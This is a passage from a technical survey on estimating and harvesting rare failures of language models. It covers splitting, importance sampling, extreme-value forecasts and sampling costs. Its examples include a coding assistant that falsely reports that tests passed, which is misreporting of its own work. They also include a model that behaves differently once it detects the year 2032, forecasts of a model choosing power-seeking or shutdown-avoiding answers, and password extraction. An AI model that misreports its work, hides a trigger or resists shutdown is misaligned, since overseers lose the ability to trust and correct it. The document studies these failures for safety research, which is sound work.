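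The reply was that this is a way of choosing what to sample from, so it is closer to importance sampling than to extrapolation. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't remove the "buffoon" error. Importance sampling has the same weakness, as seen with proposal B, although its estimate approaches the true rate as the number of samples grows. With extrapolation, more samples at the same values of α reduce the noise in the fitted line but don't correct its error.

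### Moving samples to promising partial outputs

Another family of methods splits one rare event into several common ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard version, adaptive multilevel splitting. It needs a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the event, and a series of rising levels that ends at the score that counts as a hit. At each level, the method drops the samples that fell short, copies the rest, and varies the copies so that they don't stay identical. The probability of the event is the product of the probabilities of reaching each level from the one below. For example, five probabilities of 1 in 10 multiply to 1 in 100,000, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each one.

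Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related method to half-written outputs. The target model writes all the text, so there is no proposal. The method only changes which beginnings the target continues, and how often:

1. Start with N empty outputs, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Have the target extend every output by a set number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
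3. Sort the partial outputs into bins, so that those with similar chances of becoming a hit are together.
4. Decide how many outputs each occupied bin will have in the next round, with a total of N. Liu and colleagues give every bin about the same number.
5. Within each bin, draw that many outputs at random with replacement, in proportion to their weights. This copies some and drops others. Divide the bin's total weight equally among the outputs drawn.
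6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, leaving out the binning and redrawing after the final extension. Judge the finished outputs and add up the weights of the hits. The sum is the estimate.

Suppose there are eight partial reports with a weight of 1/8 each. Seven begin with a statement that no tests ran, and one begins with "The test suite". The two kinds go into separate bins with four places each. The seven reports are reduced to four, with a weight of 7/32 each. The other report is copied four times, with a weight of 1/32 per copy, and the target continues each copy separately. If two of these copies end in a false claim and no other report does, the estimate is 2/32.

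The redrawing in step 5 leaves the expected weight of every partial output unchanged, so the estimate is unbiased however the researcher chooses the bins. Good bins make it more precise. Ideally, the researcher would sort partial outputs by their true probability of leading to a hit, which is unknown. The judge can score unfinished text, but early on there is little to score, so Liu and colleagues first group outputs whose internal activations in the model are similar and switch to the judge's score later.

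They tried this on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and looked for toxic continuations of one opening. For the same precision, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain counting, while the version using only the judge's score needed over twice as many. The gain is small, but plain counting with the same 14,336 outputs would estimate the probability as zero in about 84% of runs, compared with 3% for the best version.

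Liu and colleagues also report that their better versions differed from the reference probability by 1% to 5% on average, compared with 10.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo (described below) and 34.7% for the estimator of Angell and colleagues. This ranking means little because the reference probability, 1.24 in 100,000, was estimated from 13 hits in about a million outputs and has a relative error of about 28%.

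On Llama-3.1-8B, estimates from 1,024 outputs varied as much as plain counts would have for a request where the behavior's base rate was 2.6%, but less than half as much for one where it was 0.25%. Each comparison used only five runs.

Weighted Ensemble has another advantage when a researcher changes the definition of a hit. Liu and colleagues ran each method for one toxicity cutoff, then reused the outputs to estimate the probability for lower cutoffs. At the lowest cutoff, the better versions of Weighted Ensemble were still within about 2% of the reference, while the two methods with proposals had errors of around 60%. A proposal aimed at the old definition rarely produces the outputs that count as hits only under the new definition. This problem would arise if a researcher read the first outputs and decided that the judge was too strict.

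#### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, also copy promising beginnings and drop others, but they train a network to recognize them. Its output, the twist ψₜ, estimates how likely the first t tokens are to lead to a hit. At each step, every partial output gets a weight of

[P(token)/Q(token)] · ψₜ/ψₜ₋₁

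and the method redraws all the partial outputs in proportion to these weights. At the last step the judge's verdict takes the place of ψₜ. The product of the average weights over all steps is an unbiased estimate of the base rate, even if the twists are poor.

A single genuine hit from the target lets the researcher check this estimate. The average logarithm of the estimate over many runs is never above the logarithm of the true rate. If every run instead keeps the known hit as one of its outputs, the average is never below that logarithm. When the two averages are close, the researcher therefore knows the true rate to within a narrow range.

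Training the twists involves comparing hits with other outputs, and Yang and colleagues object that finding those hits can itself be a rare-event problem. They make the same objection to how Angell and colleagues choose a proposal.

#### Editing an output step by step

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from statistical physics. The method starts with a complete output, cuts it at a random point, and has the model rewrite everything after the cut. It tends to keep the new version if it scores closer to the behavior, and keeps it with a lower probability if it scores further away. Over many edits, the outputs follow a tilted distribution, proportional to e^(−λφ(y)) · P(y), where φ is the score and λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. The researchers run this at several values of λ and combine the results with some ordinary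 samples to recover probabilities under the original model.

They studied how often a TinyStories model writes text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each approach, the tilted runs estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could detect. Doubling the number of steps still changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly 100%, so those estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

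The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, only a way to have the model continue a given beginning. It also needs a score that changes gradually, because a judge that only answers yes or no can't show whether an edit brings the output closer to the target behavior. Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a smoother substitute score. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities, it found no hits for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

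### Which methods also produce hits

A researcher who wants to build a model organism needs the rare outputs as well as an estimate of their probability, and the methods differ in which model generates those outputs.

| Method | Who writes the text | Usable hits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | Target | Yes, a random sample of the target's hits |
| Weighted Ensemble | Target | Yes, with weights and shared beginnings |
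| Step-by-step editing | Target | Yes, after correcting for the tilt |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Target, steered by the twists | Approximately |
| Importance sampling | Proposal, or proposal and target together | Only after redrawing by weight |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | In-between models | No, only an estimate |

In the toxic-story test, 77% of the outputs from the best version of Weighted Ensemble were hits, compared with a base rate of about 1 in 80,000. Many of these hits would have shared the same opening because they descended from copies of one partial output, so they are less useful than the same number of independent hits. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method barely increased the share of hits. For the request with a base rate of 2.6%, 2.9% of the outputs were hits.

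Hits from importance sampling are off-policy, since another model generated at least part of them. Zhao and colleagues describe correcting for this by redrawing the outputs at random in proportion to their weights. With enough samples, the distribution of the redrawn hits approaches that of the target's own hits. But if a few outputs hold nearly all the weight, the redrawn set is mostly copies of those few.

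*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats all possible outputs as a tree that branches at every token, searches the tree for harmful outputs, and adds up their probabilities under the target model. The total is a lower bound on the base rate, with no sampling error. In the three-word example, finding "passed" proves that the rate is at least 0.000008. When outputs are long, each harmful output has a tiny probability, so the search must stop at partial outputs that already count as harmful. This requires every continuation to be harmful too, which would not be true if an assistant claimed the tests passed and corrected itself two sentences later.

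## Estimating how often failures occur across many prompts

False test reports can be rare overall even if the assistant makes one nearly every time it gets a certain kind of prompt, because users may seldom send such prompts. Sampling one prompt many times won't reveal this failure unless the researcher happens to pick a prompt of that kind. The methods in this section estimate how often failures occur across a distribution of prompts.

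### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a version of the problem in which all the chance lies in the prompt. Their models always pick the most probable next token, so a given prompt either produces the rare output or doesn't. If D is a fixed distribution of prompts, t is a target token and M(x) is the token that the model picks after prompt x, the task is to estimate

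q = P[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D.

Low probability estimation is the term used at the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, for estimating how often rare failures occur across many prompts. The Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents such estimates as a possible way to reduce worst-case behavior, including deception. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a date that is rare in prompts today but will be ordinary by then.

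Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, and target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. To establish the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion. Each estimation method had a budget of only 2¹⁶, or 65,536. With that budget, plain counting would find no hits about half the time for the most common targets, and almost always for the rarest. (The rarest would appear only about four times even in 4.3 billion prompts, so their "true" probabilities are themselves uncertain by about 50%.)

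They compared two families of methods. One searches for prompts that trigger the target token and applies importance sampling, as in the previous section, but with weights that compare the probabilities of prompts instead of outputs. One of its search methods uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, then draws a token for each position independently. The other changes a prompt a little at a time and tends to keep changes that raise the logit.

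The other family, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary prompts, records the internal activations, and estimates how often similar activations would give the target token the highest logit. It doesn't need to find a prompt that triggers the target token. The simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and calculates the chance that the gap closes. The better version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into a part that affects the target and a remainder, then combines parts from different prompts, so 1,000 recorded activations yield a million candidates. It assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

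Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain counting. A contributor to the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, asked for an opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper, called this a negative result for the center's agenda, because activation extrapolation, which the center's ideas inspired, did worse than importance sampling, the baseline. The contributor added that these were only first experiments. Hilton still considers methods that use a model's internals more promising. The 2032 example suggests why, since a search over prompts works only if it finds the trigger.

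### How the scoring affects the ranking

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

q/p − log(q/p) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero, which search methods return when they find no triggering prompt, has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula whose constants they fitted to the true probabilities.

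*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that nobody has the true probabilities in practice, so the adjusted scores don't show how well a method would do on a new problem. It proposes a loss that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

The same paper applies adaptive multilevel splitting to activations instead of outputs. The method scores each activation by how close it comes to making the target token the model's most likely output. It varies the copied activations in small random steps, keeping them close to a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates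 much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate.

A safety auditor may prefer a method that tends to overestimate the failure rate, but for a researcher collecting failures to train on, an estimate ten times too high means drawing only a tenth of the samples needed. The activation methods also don't produce prompts. A recombined or adjusted activation may not correspond to any text, so the researcher learns that triggering prompts probably exist but has none to sample from.

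Searching over prompts with importance sampling requires the exact probability of every prompt under D. Wu and Hilton could calculate these probabilities for their artificial distributions, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will send a particular request to a coding assistant.

### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test set

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* presents a method that needs only a random sample of prompts and also allows for variation in the model's outputs. It measures the elicitation probability, or base rate p(x), of each prompt in a small test set and forecasts the highest value in a much larger set.

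It first converts each base rate to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values in large samples tend toward one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. The method assumes the Gumbel type. In that case, for high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that only 1 in n prompts exceeds is then

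Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The researchers motivate the Gumbel assumption by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, where a model's error falls predictably with more computation. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization, so they expect the results to follow a similar curve. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that the line will fit.

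For a worked example, suppose a researcher measures the coding assistant's base rate of false test reports on 1,000 prompts. The highest rate is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. To keep the arithmetic short, the line here goes through these two points only. The value of −log p is 13.8 for the tenth prompt and 9.2 for the first, so it shrinks by a factor of 1.5 when prompts become ten times as selective. The forecast assumes that every further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again:

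| Number of prompts | −log p | Highest base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

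Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The alternative method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The method did better at forecasting the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a threshold between 10% and 90%. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of six), compared with more than three orders of magnitude for the bell curve. This forecast is more useful for planning how to collect failures for training because it estimates how many prompts often produce them, not just how often the most failure-prone prompt does.

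A second set of experiments came closer to testing misbehavior that nobody asked for. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. Forecasts matter most when no system prompt in the test set has raised that probability above 0.5, and in those cases the average error was 0.14. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in open-ended tasks.

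#### Measuring the rates that go into the forecast

The forecast needs base rates that are often too low to measure by sampling. In most of the experiments on harmful requests, the researchers instead calculated the probability of one specific sentence, or of one keyword in it. This takes a single pass through the model but doesn't count any other wording that gives the same information.

In a smaller test with repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest rate would exceed 0.5. The fit uses only the ten highest rates, so sampling can stop early on prompts that are unlikely to be among them.

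Angell and colleagues consider the fixed sentence a weakness and instead estimate the probability that a request gets any harmful answer. They suggest combining these estimates with methods like Wu and Hilton's that work over a distribution of requests. The estimates could also replace the fixed-sentence probabilities in the Gumbel forecast, which would extend the forecast to untested requests and to behaviors that can be worded in many ways.

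Anthropic describes the forecast as a way to extrapolate from a few thousand tested queries to millions. The published experiments extrapolate up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but the comparisons of highest probabilities stop at 90,000 prompts. The experiments also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so a forecast based on today's requests would miss a model that changes its behavior in 2032.

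### Why the forecast is usually too high and sometimes far too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) breaks the forecast's error into several parts. One part, present even when the line is the right shape, depends on how many top scores go into the fit and how far the forecast extends. For nearly any choice of these a practitioner would make, it raises the forecast on average. The likely reason is that random variation in the ten scores makes the fitted line too flat, and a flatter line reaches any given level of rarity at a higher score. This agrees with the original experiments, where only 34% of forecasts of the highest probability were too low.

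Another part of the error comes from curvature. If high scores become rare faster than a straight line implies, the forecast is too high, which adds to the first error. If they become rare more slowly, the two errors partly cancel. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the shape of the tail varied widely across several measures of real chat conversations, including toxicity and response length, so no single correction would work for all of them.

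The serious underestimates occur when the larger set contains a kind of failure that is, by chance, absent from the test set. To study this, Schwarzer and Niekum gave a language model a one-word password and told the model never to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, and a small fraction were much more effective. In one example, the line predicted a highest score of −0.04 (a probability of 35%), but the actual highest was 2.6 (93%).

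The coding assistant could have the same problem. Suppose that 1 in every 5,000 prompts comes with a test suite that times out, and that the assistant then claims half the time that the tests passed. A random test set of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no such prompt. A researcher might then get the forecast in the table above, which predicts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will fail 1 time in 60. But those 100,000 prompts would include about 20 that fail half the time. The researcher couldn't detect this from the ten highest scores, because they all come from prompts where the tests ran normally or not at all.

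Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning a model so that the line fits its failures better. On the password task, this reduced the squared error of the worst-prompt forecast about 60-fold. Because fine-tuning changes the model, it wouldn't suit a researcher who wants to collect misbehavior from the original.

### When failures share a feature

Some failures cluster on prompts with a common feature, and a researcher who finds that feature can estimate the failure rate with fewer samples. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with school math problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They turned nine problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, generated about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three small models.

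In one template, a juggler has some number of balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors on this template occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7. With 84 golf balls, for example, the model answered that 12 were blue instead of 24. A single value also accounted for 86% of the errors in a template given to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 81% in one given to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

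Kim and colleagues find these values with the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues also used, but here it chooses prompts and not proposal models:

1. Draw problems with every value equally likely.
2. Collect the problems that the model gets wrong, and weight each one to correct for how often the current distribution draws it.
3. Move the probability of each value a tenth of the way toward its weighted share of the errors.
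4. Repeat this ten times, then mix in some of the original distribution so that no problem becomes impossible to draw.
5. Estimate the overall error rate by importance sampling.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on one template, but many were only one- to fivefold. The savings depended heavily on majority voting, in which Kim and colleagues had each model answer a problem several times and counted a failure only if the most common answer was wrong. The 156-fold saving required 16 votes per problem. With 8 votes it fell to 2.8-fold, and with 4 it almost disappeared.

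Voting removes a model's occasional mistakes but leaves the problems it consistently gets wrong. A harvest collects single outputs, including the occasional mistakes, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well without voting. They also say the method may offer little improvement when errors are spread over many inputs. Most of the failure rates they measured precisely were 0.01% or higher, although the paper's title refers to 99.999% accuracy, a failure rate of 0.001%. For model-template pairs with no observed failures, they could only give an upper bound of 0.00053%.

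### Choosing prompts for a harvest

A researcher can use a forecast to infer that a productive prompt probably exists, but not to identify it. In the worked example, the best of the 1,000 tested prompts has a base rate of 1 in 10,000, so collecting 200 hits from it takes about 2 million outputs. Collecting them from the best of 100,000 prompts should take only 12,000, but finding that prompt by drawing 100 outputs from each would take 10 million, five times as many as using the best prompt already found. Screening that many prompts is worthwhile only if the researcher can rank them with less compute, using a method such as Logit Path Extrapolation, or can drop most of them after a few outputs.

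The calculation changes if a few prompts produce most of the failures, as with the test suites that time out. If all other prompts have a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the average over all prompts is about 1 in 9,000, and a researcher who sees only that average could think the behavior is uniformly rare. Drawing one output for each of 200,000 different prompts should produce about 22 failures, 20 of them from prompts with a timeout. Drawing 20 more outputs from each prompt that produced a failure would then yield about 200 more failures from 440 outputs. Collecting 200 failures with one output per prompt would take about 1.8 million outputs.

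Sampling again from the prompts that produced hits works because a prompt's chance of producing one is proportional to its base rate. When rates vary widely, the prompts behind the first hits therefore produce hits much more often than average. If every prompt had the same rate of 1 in 9,000, the 440 extra outputs would contain no hits about 95% of the time, but checking would have taken little sampling.

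Existing data may show whether a few prompts fail far more often than a low average suggests. Suppose a search drew the same number of outputs from each of 10,000 prompts and found 20 failures. If all the prompts had the same failure rate, the chance that at least two failures came from the same prompt would be only about 2%. Even one repeat is therefore good evidence that some prompts produce failures much more often than others.

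Forecasts can also help a researcher choose between two sources of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tested this by comparing prompts from a cheap model with a smaller number from an expensive one, for the same total cost. The forecasts correctly identified the source with the higher maximum 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the source that won more often. When the two maxima differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

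Resampling prompts that have already produced failures takes the fewest samples, but it also yields the least varied failures. In the timeout example, this method gives 200 failures from about 20 programming tasks, while drawing one output per prompt gives 200 failures from 200 tasks. A researcher who notices that the prompts with frequent failures involve slow test suites can write new prompts of that kind and get both variety and a high yield. The measured base rate would then apply only to those prompts, not to ordinary use.

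## What the sampling costs

Collecting k hits at base rate p takes about k/p samples, or k/(ps) if the judge recognizes only a share s of the hits. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, collecting 200 false test reports takes about 20 million samples, or 25 million if the judge misses a fifth of them. These figures are averages, so even with a judge that misses nothing, a researcher who draws 20 million samples has almost an even chance of finding fewer than 200 reports. A 95% chance of finding at least 200 takes about 22.5 million.

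### The price of 200 hits

At 500 tokens per report, 20 million outputs come to ten billion tokens. Companies that run language models charge by the token, and they charge more for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text it reads).

OpenRouter's *Qwen3.5-9B*, a page on a marketplace for hosted models, lists prices as low as $0.08 per million input tokens and $0.13 per million output tokens for a small model whose weights anyone can download. At that price, the ten billion output tokens cost $1,300. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the company's most capable model at $50 per million output tokens, or $25 for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer. The same ten billion tokens cost $250,000 at the batch price. They cost $100,000 with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Pricing* lists at $10 per million output tokens in batch.

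Prompts add to the cost. If each prompt has 2,000 tokens, most of them program code, the 20 million requests contain 40 billion input tokens. These cost $3,200 with the small model, which is more than the reports cost, and $200,000 with GPT-6 Astra in batch. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each report, the output costs five times as much.

A frontier model may also be closed to fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't offer it for GPT-6 Astra, so an outside researcher could pay for all the sampling and still be unable to train the model on the results. Time is less of an obstacle, because OpenAI's highest usage tier allows 15,000 requests a minute, enough for 20 million requests in about 22 hours.

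A coding assistant that edits files and runs commands produces far more text than a 500-token report. At 50,000 tokens per run, the same 20 million samples come to a trillion tokens. Suppose the model reads 40,000 of the tokens in each run, as files and command output, and writes the other 10,000. A run then costs $0.0045 with the small model and $0.90 with GPT-6 Astra at the standard price, so 20 million runs cost $90,000 or $18 million. Batch discounts are hard to use because each step of a run depends on the result of the previous step.

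The bill would be higher than this, because the software sends the whole conversation so far back to the model after every command. With 20 commands per run and an average of 25,000 tokens of earlier text, the model re-reads 500,000 tokens per run. Even at OpenAI's reduced price for repeated text, that adds $0.50 per run and brings the total to about $28 million. As a check, Anthropic prices an example one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5, with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens, at $0.58. Twenty million such sessions would cost $11.6 million.

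The assistant also needs a computer to work on. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for a container that runs code, with a minimum of five minutes. At that rate, 20 million five-minute runs cost about $83,000, nearly as much as the small model's tokens.

The table shows how the cost of 200 hits changes with the base rate. It counts each token once and leaves out the containers, the judge and the prompts of the short reports.

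| Base rate | Outputs | Tokens, short reports | Small model | GPT-6 Astra, batch | Tokens, agent runs | Small model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 200,000 | 100 million | $13 | $2,500 | 10 billion | $900 | $180,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 million | 1 billion | $130 | $25,000 | 100 billion | $9,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 million | 10 billion | $1,300 | $250,000 | 1 trillion | $90,000 | $18 million |
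| 1 in 1 million | 200 million | 100 billion | $13,000 | $2.5 million | 10 trillion | $900,000 | $180 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 billion | 1 trillion | $130,000 | $25 million | 100 trillion | $9 million | $1.8 billion |

### Judging every output

The judge has to check all 20 million outputs, which can cost more than sampling them if the target model is cheap. Suppose the judge reads 1,000 tokens per output (its instructions, the report and the log of commands) and writes a ten-token verdict. At batch prices, judging the 20 million short reports with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $42,000, over 30 times the cost of generating them with the small model. If the judge also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the total would be about $140,000. Some behaviors need more than one verdict per output. When Angell and colleagues measured sycophancy and hallucination, they had their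 judge score each response twice, once for the behavior and once for coherence.

A cheap first check can remove most of the outputs before the expensive judge sees them. The cost per hit is then

(c₀ + c₁ + f·c₂)/(ps)

where c₀ is the cost of sampling one output, c₁ the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the expensive judge, f the share of outputs that pass the first check, and s the share of hits that survive both. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, could run the first check on all 20 million reports for about $1,050. If it passes 1% of them, Opus 5.5 judges the remaining 200,000 for $420. But each hit that the first check misses has to be replaced by drawing more samples, and that is expensive if the target model is. The table gives the cost of sampling and judging together, assuming that Opus 5.5 makes no mistakes.

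| Judging method | Small target model | GPT-6 Astra as target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 judges everything | $43,300 | $292,000 |
| Haiku 5.5 first, missing 10% of hits | $3,100 | $279,000 |
| Haiku 5.5 first, missing 20% of hits | $3,500 | $314,000 |

A crude first check cuts the cost by more than 90% with the small model but barely reduces it with GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6 Astra, a first check that misses a fifth of the hits raises the overall cost.

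With agent runs, reading becomes the main expense. Reading 20 million runs of 50,000 tokens each costs about $50,000 with Haiku 5.5 and $2 million with Opus 5.5, at batch prices. A short program can check for false test reports at almost no cost by searching the logs for a test command. But a model has to read every run to find behavior that leaves no such trace, like hiding uncertainty. All these estimates assume that the outputs that pass the judge really are hits, which is doubtful at such low base rates.

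### Why prompts differ in yield

The budget k/p uses the average base rate, and the prompts behind that average can be very uneven. The clearest evidence comes from work on solving problems by repeated attempts. Brown and colleagues, in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For most of their models and tasks, coverage c approximately followed

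−log c = a·k⁻ᵇ

with constants a and b for each model and task. Once coverage is high, this makes the share of unsolved problems fall as a power law.

That is slower than one might expect, because the chance of failing every attempt on a single problem falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems, using 128 math problems and 159 harmful requests. The power law appears only in the average, because the problems still unsolved after many attempts are those with tiny success rates. They proved that an exponent of b requires the density of problems with success rate p to behave like pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. Failures fell faster than a power law for Llama 3 8B, which fits this explanation because jailbreak attempts succeeded on every request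 within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very resistant requests. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had earlier derived a power law by assuming that difficulty follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), halving the share of prompts without a success requires 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is about ten times as many when b is 0.3. The paper also allows for problems that no amount of sampling will solve.

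For a harvest, the total number of hits still grows in proportion to the number of samples. The slow growth affects how many different prompts the hits come from. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts for the coding assistant. Ten of them have a base rate of 9 in 10,000 and the other 990 have a base rate of 1 in a million, which gives an average of 1 in 100,000. There are several ways to collect 200 hits:

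| Plan | Outputs | Prompts with a hit | Small model, reports only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only the ten productive prompts | 220,000 | 10 | $14 |
| Sample every prompt equally | 20 million | about 30 | $1,300 |
| Drop each prompt after its first hit | 190 million | 200 | $12,000 |

The cheapest plan gives 20 false reports on each of ten programming tasks. Their wording may differ, but many will share the same task, obstacle and false claim. Kim and colleagues found this kind of repetition in math errors. On one template, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept getting 35 × 43 wrong, and on another, Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly converted cups into teaspoons when the problem didn't call for it. The failures collected from such prompts would mostly repeat one mistake.

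*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) gives a rule for spreading the samples. If prompt i has base rate pᵢ and receives Nᵢ samples, the expected number of prompts with at least one hit is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^Nᵢ]

The method first draws a few samples from every prompt to estimate pᵢ, then divides the rest of the budget to make this sum as large as possible. Each further sample from a prompt adds less to the sum than the one before, so the method moves on to other prompts. Maximizing the total number of hits, Σ pᵢNᵢ, would put the rest of the budget into the prompt with the highest pᵢ. A practical compromise is to cap the number of hits per prompt at, say, five.

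A pilot run can help predict how many prompts a larger budget would reach. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem and uses it to predict coverage at larger k. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) converts such a curve into coverage for a given cost. On synthetic data, a similar fit by Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual method. These forecasts depend on how rates are distributed below the lowest rate the pilot can measure. In the example, a pilot with 1,000 samples per prompt would produce about ten hits, nine of them from the productive prompts. The most varied plan depends on whether the rate on the other prompts is 1 in a million or 1 in a billion, and the pilot could hardly distinguish the two.

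### Savings that keep the model's own outputs

Some ways of saving money don't change the distribution of hits. A model processes the prompt before it writes anything, and this work is the same for every output from that prompt, so the software can do it once and store the result. For a stored prompt, Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price on Opus 5.5. With 2,000-token prompts, this lowers the batch cost of 40 billion input tokens from $80,000 to about $4,000. Storage saves money when many outputs share a prompt, which is another incentive to concentrate the sampling on a few prompts.

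The researcher can also stop a run as soon as it can no longer become a hit. For example, if a hit means the assistant claims to have run tests when none ran, a run can't be a hit once the assistant has run them. If nine out of ten runs reach that point, halfway through on average, stopping them there saves 45% of the tokens and loses no hits.

Stopping a run because it looks unpromising is riskier. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activations can predict early whether a response will be unsafe. But a false test report may look ordinary until its last sentence, so a rule based on early signs would discard such hits and keep the more obvious ones. One remedy is to continue a random tenth of the unpromising runs and count each hit from them ten times. Weighted Ensemble corrects the bias similarly, by weighting the partial outputs.

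### Resampling another model's outputs

Importance sampling can supply training examples as well as an estimate if the researcher keeps the proposal model's hits and resamples them in proportion to their weights, w = P/Q.

The usual measure of how well this has worked is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

summed over the hits. If all 200 hits have equal weights, it is 200. If one hit has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1. Proposal A from the three-word example produces 200 hits of equal weight in about 400 outputs. Proposal B, which almost never writes "green", needs about 80,000 outputs for an effective sample size of 200. Both need far fewer than 20 million, but with proposal B a researcher who stopped at 400 outputs would probably have no "green" in the harvest and no warning of the gap.

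The method is limited mainly by the length of the output. Suppose the logarithm of P/Q for each token varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total over n tokens then has a variance of 0.01n, and if it is roughly normal, the effective sample size is about e^(−0.01n) times the number of hits. For a 500-token report, that factor is 0.7%, so 200 effective hits take about 30,000 hits from the proposal. If half the proposal's outputs are hits, that requires 60,000 samples, over 300 times fewer than plain sampling. For an agent run in which the model generates 10,000 tokens, the factor is e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the method fails completely. It could only work there if the proposal generated a short stretch and the target generated everything else.

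Redrawn examples are not literally the model's own samples, so they are off-policy. If the effective sample size is large, however, their distribution is close to that of real hits, and fine-tuning on them should have nearly the same effect. A researcher who describes such examples as on-policy should therefore report the effective sample size. The method also requires both models' probabilities for each text, and the version by Angell and colleagues requires the target's weights, because it builds the proposal by altering the target's activations.

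### Amplifying the difference between two checkpoints

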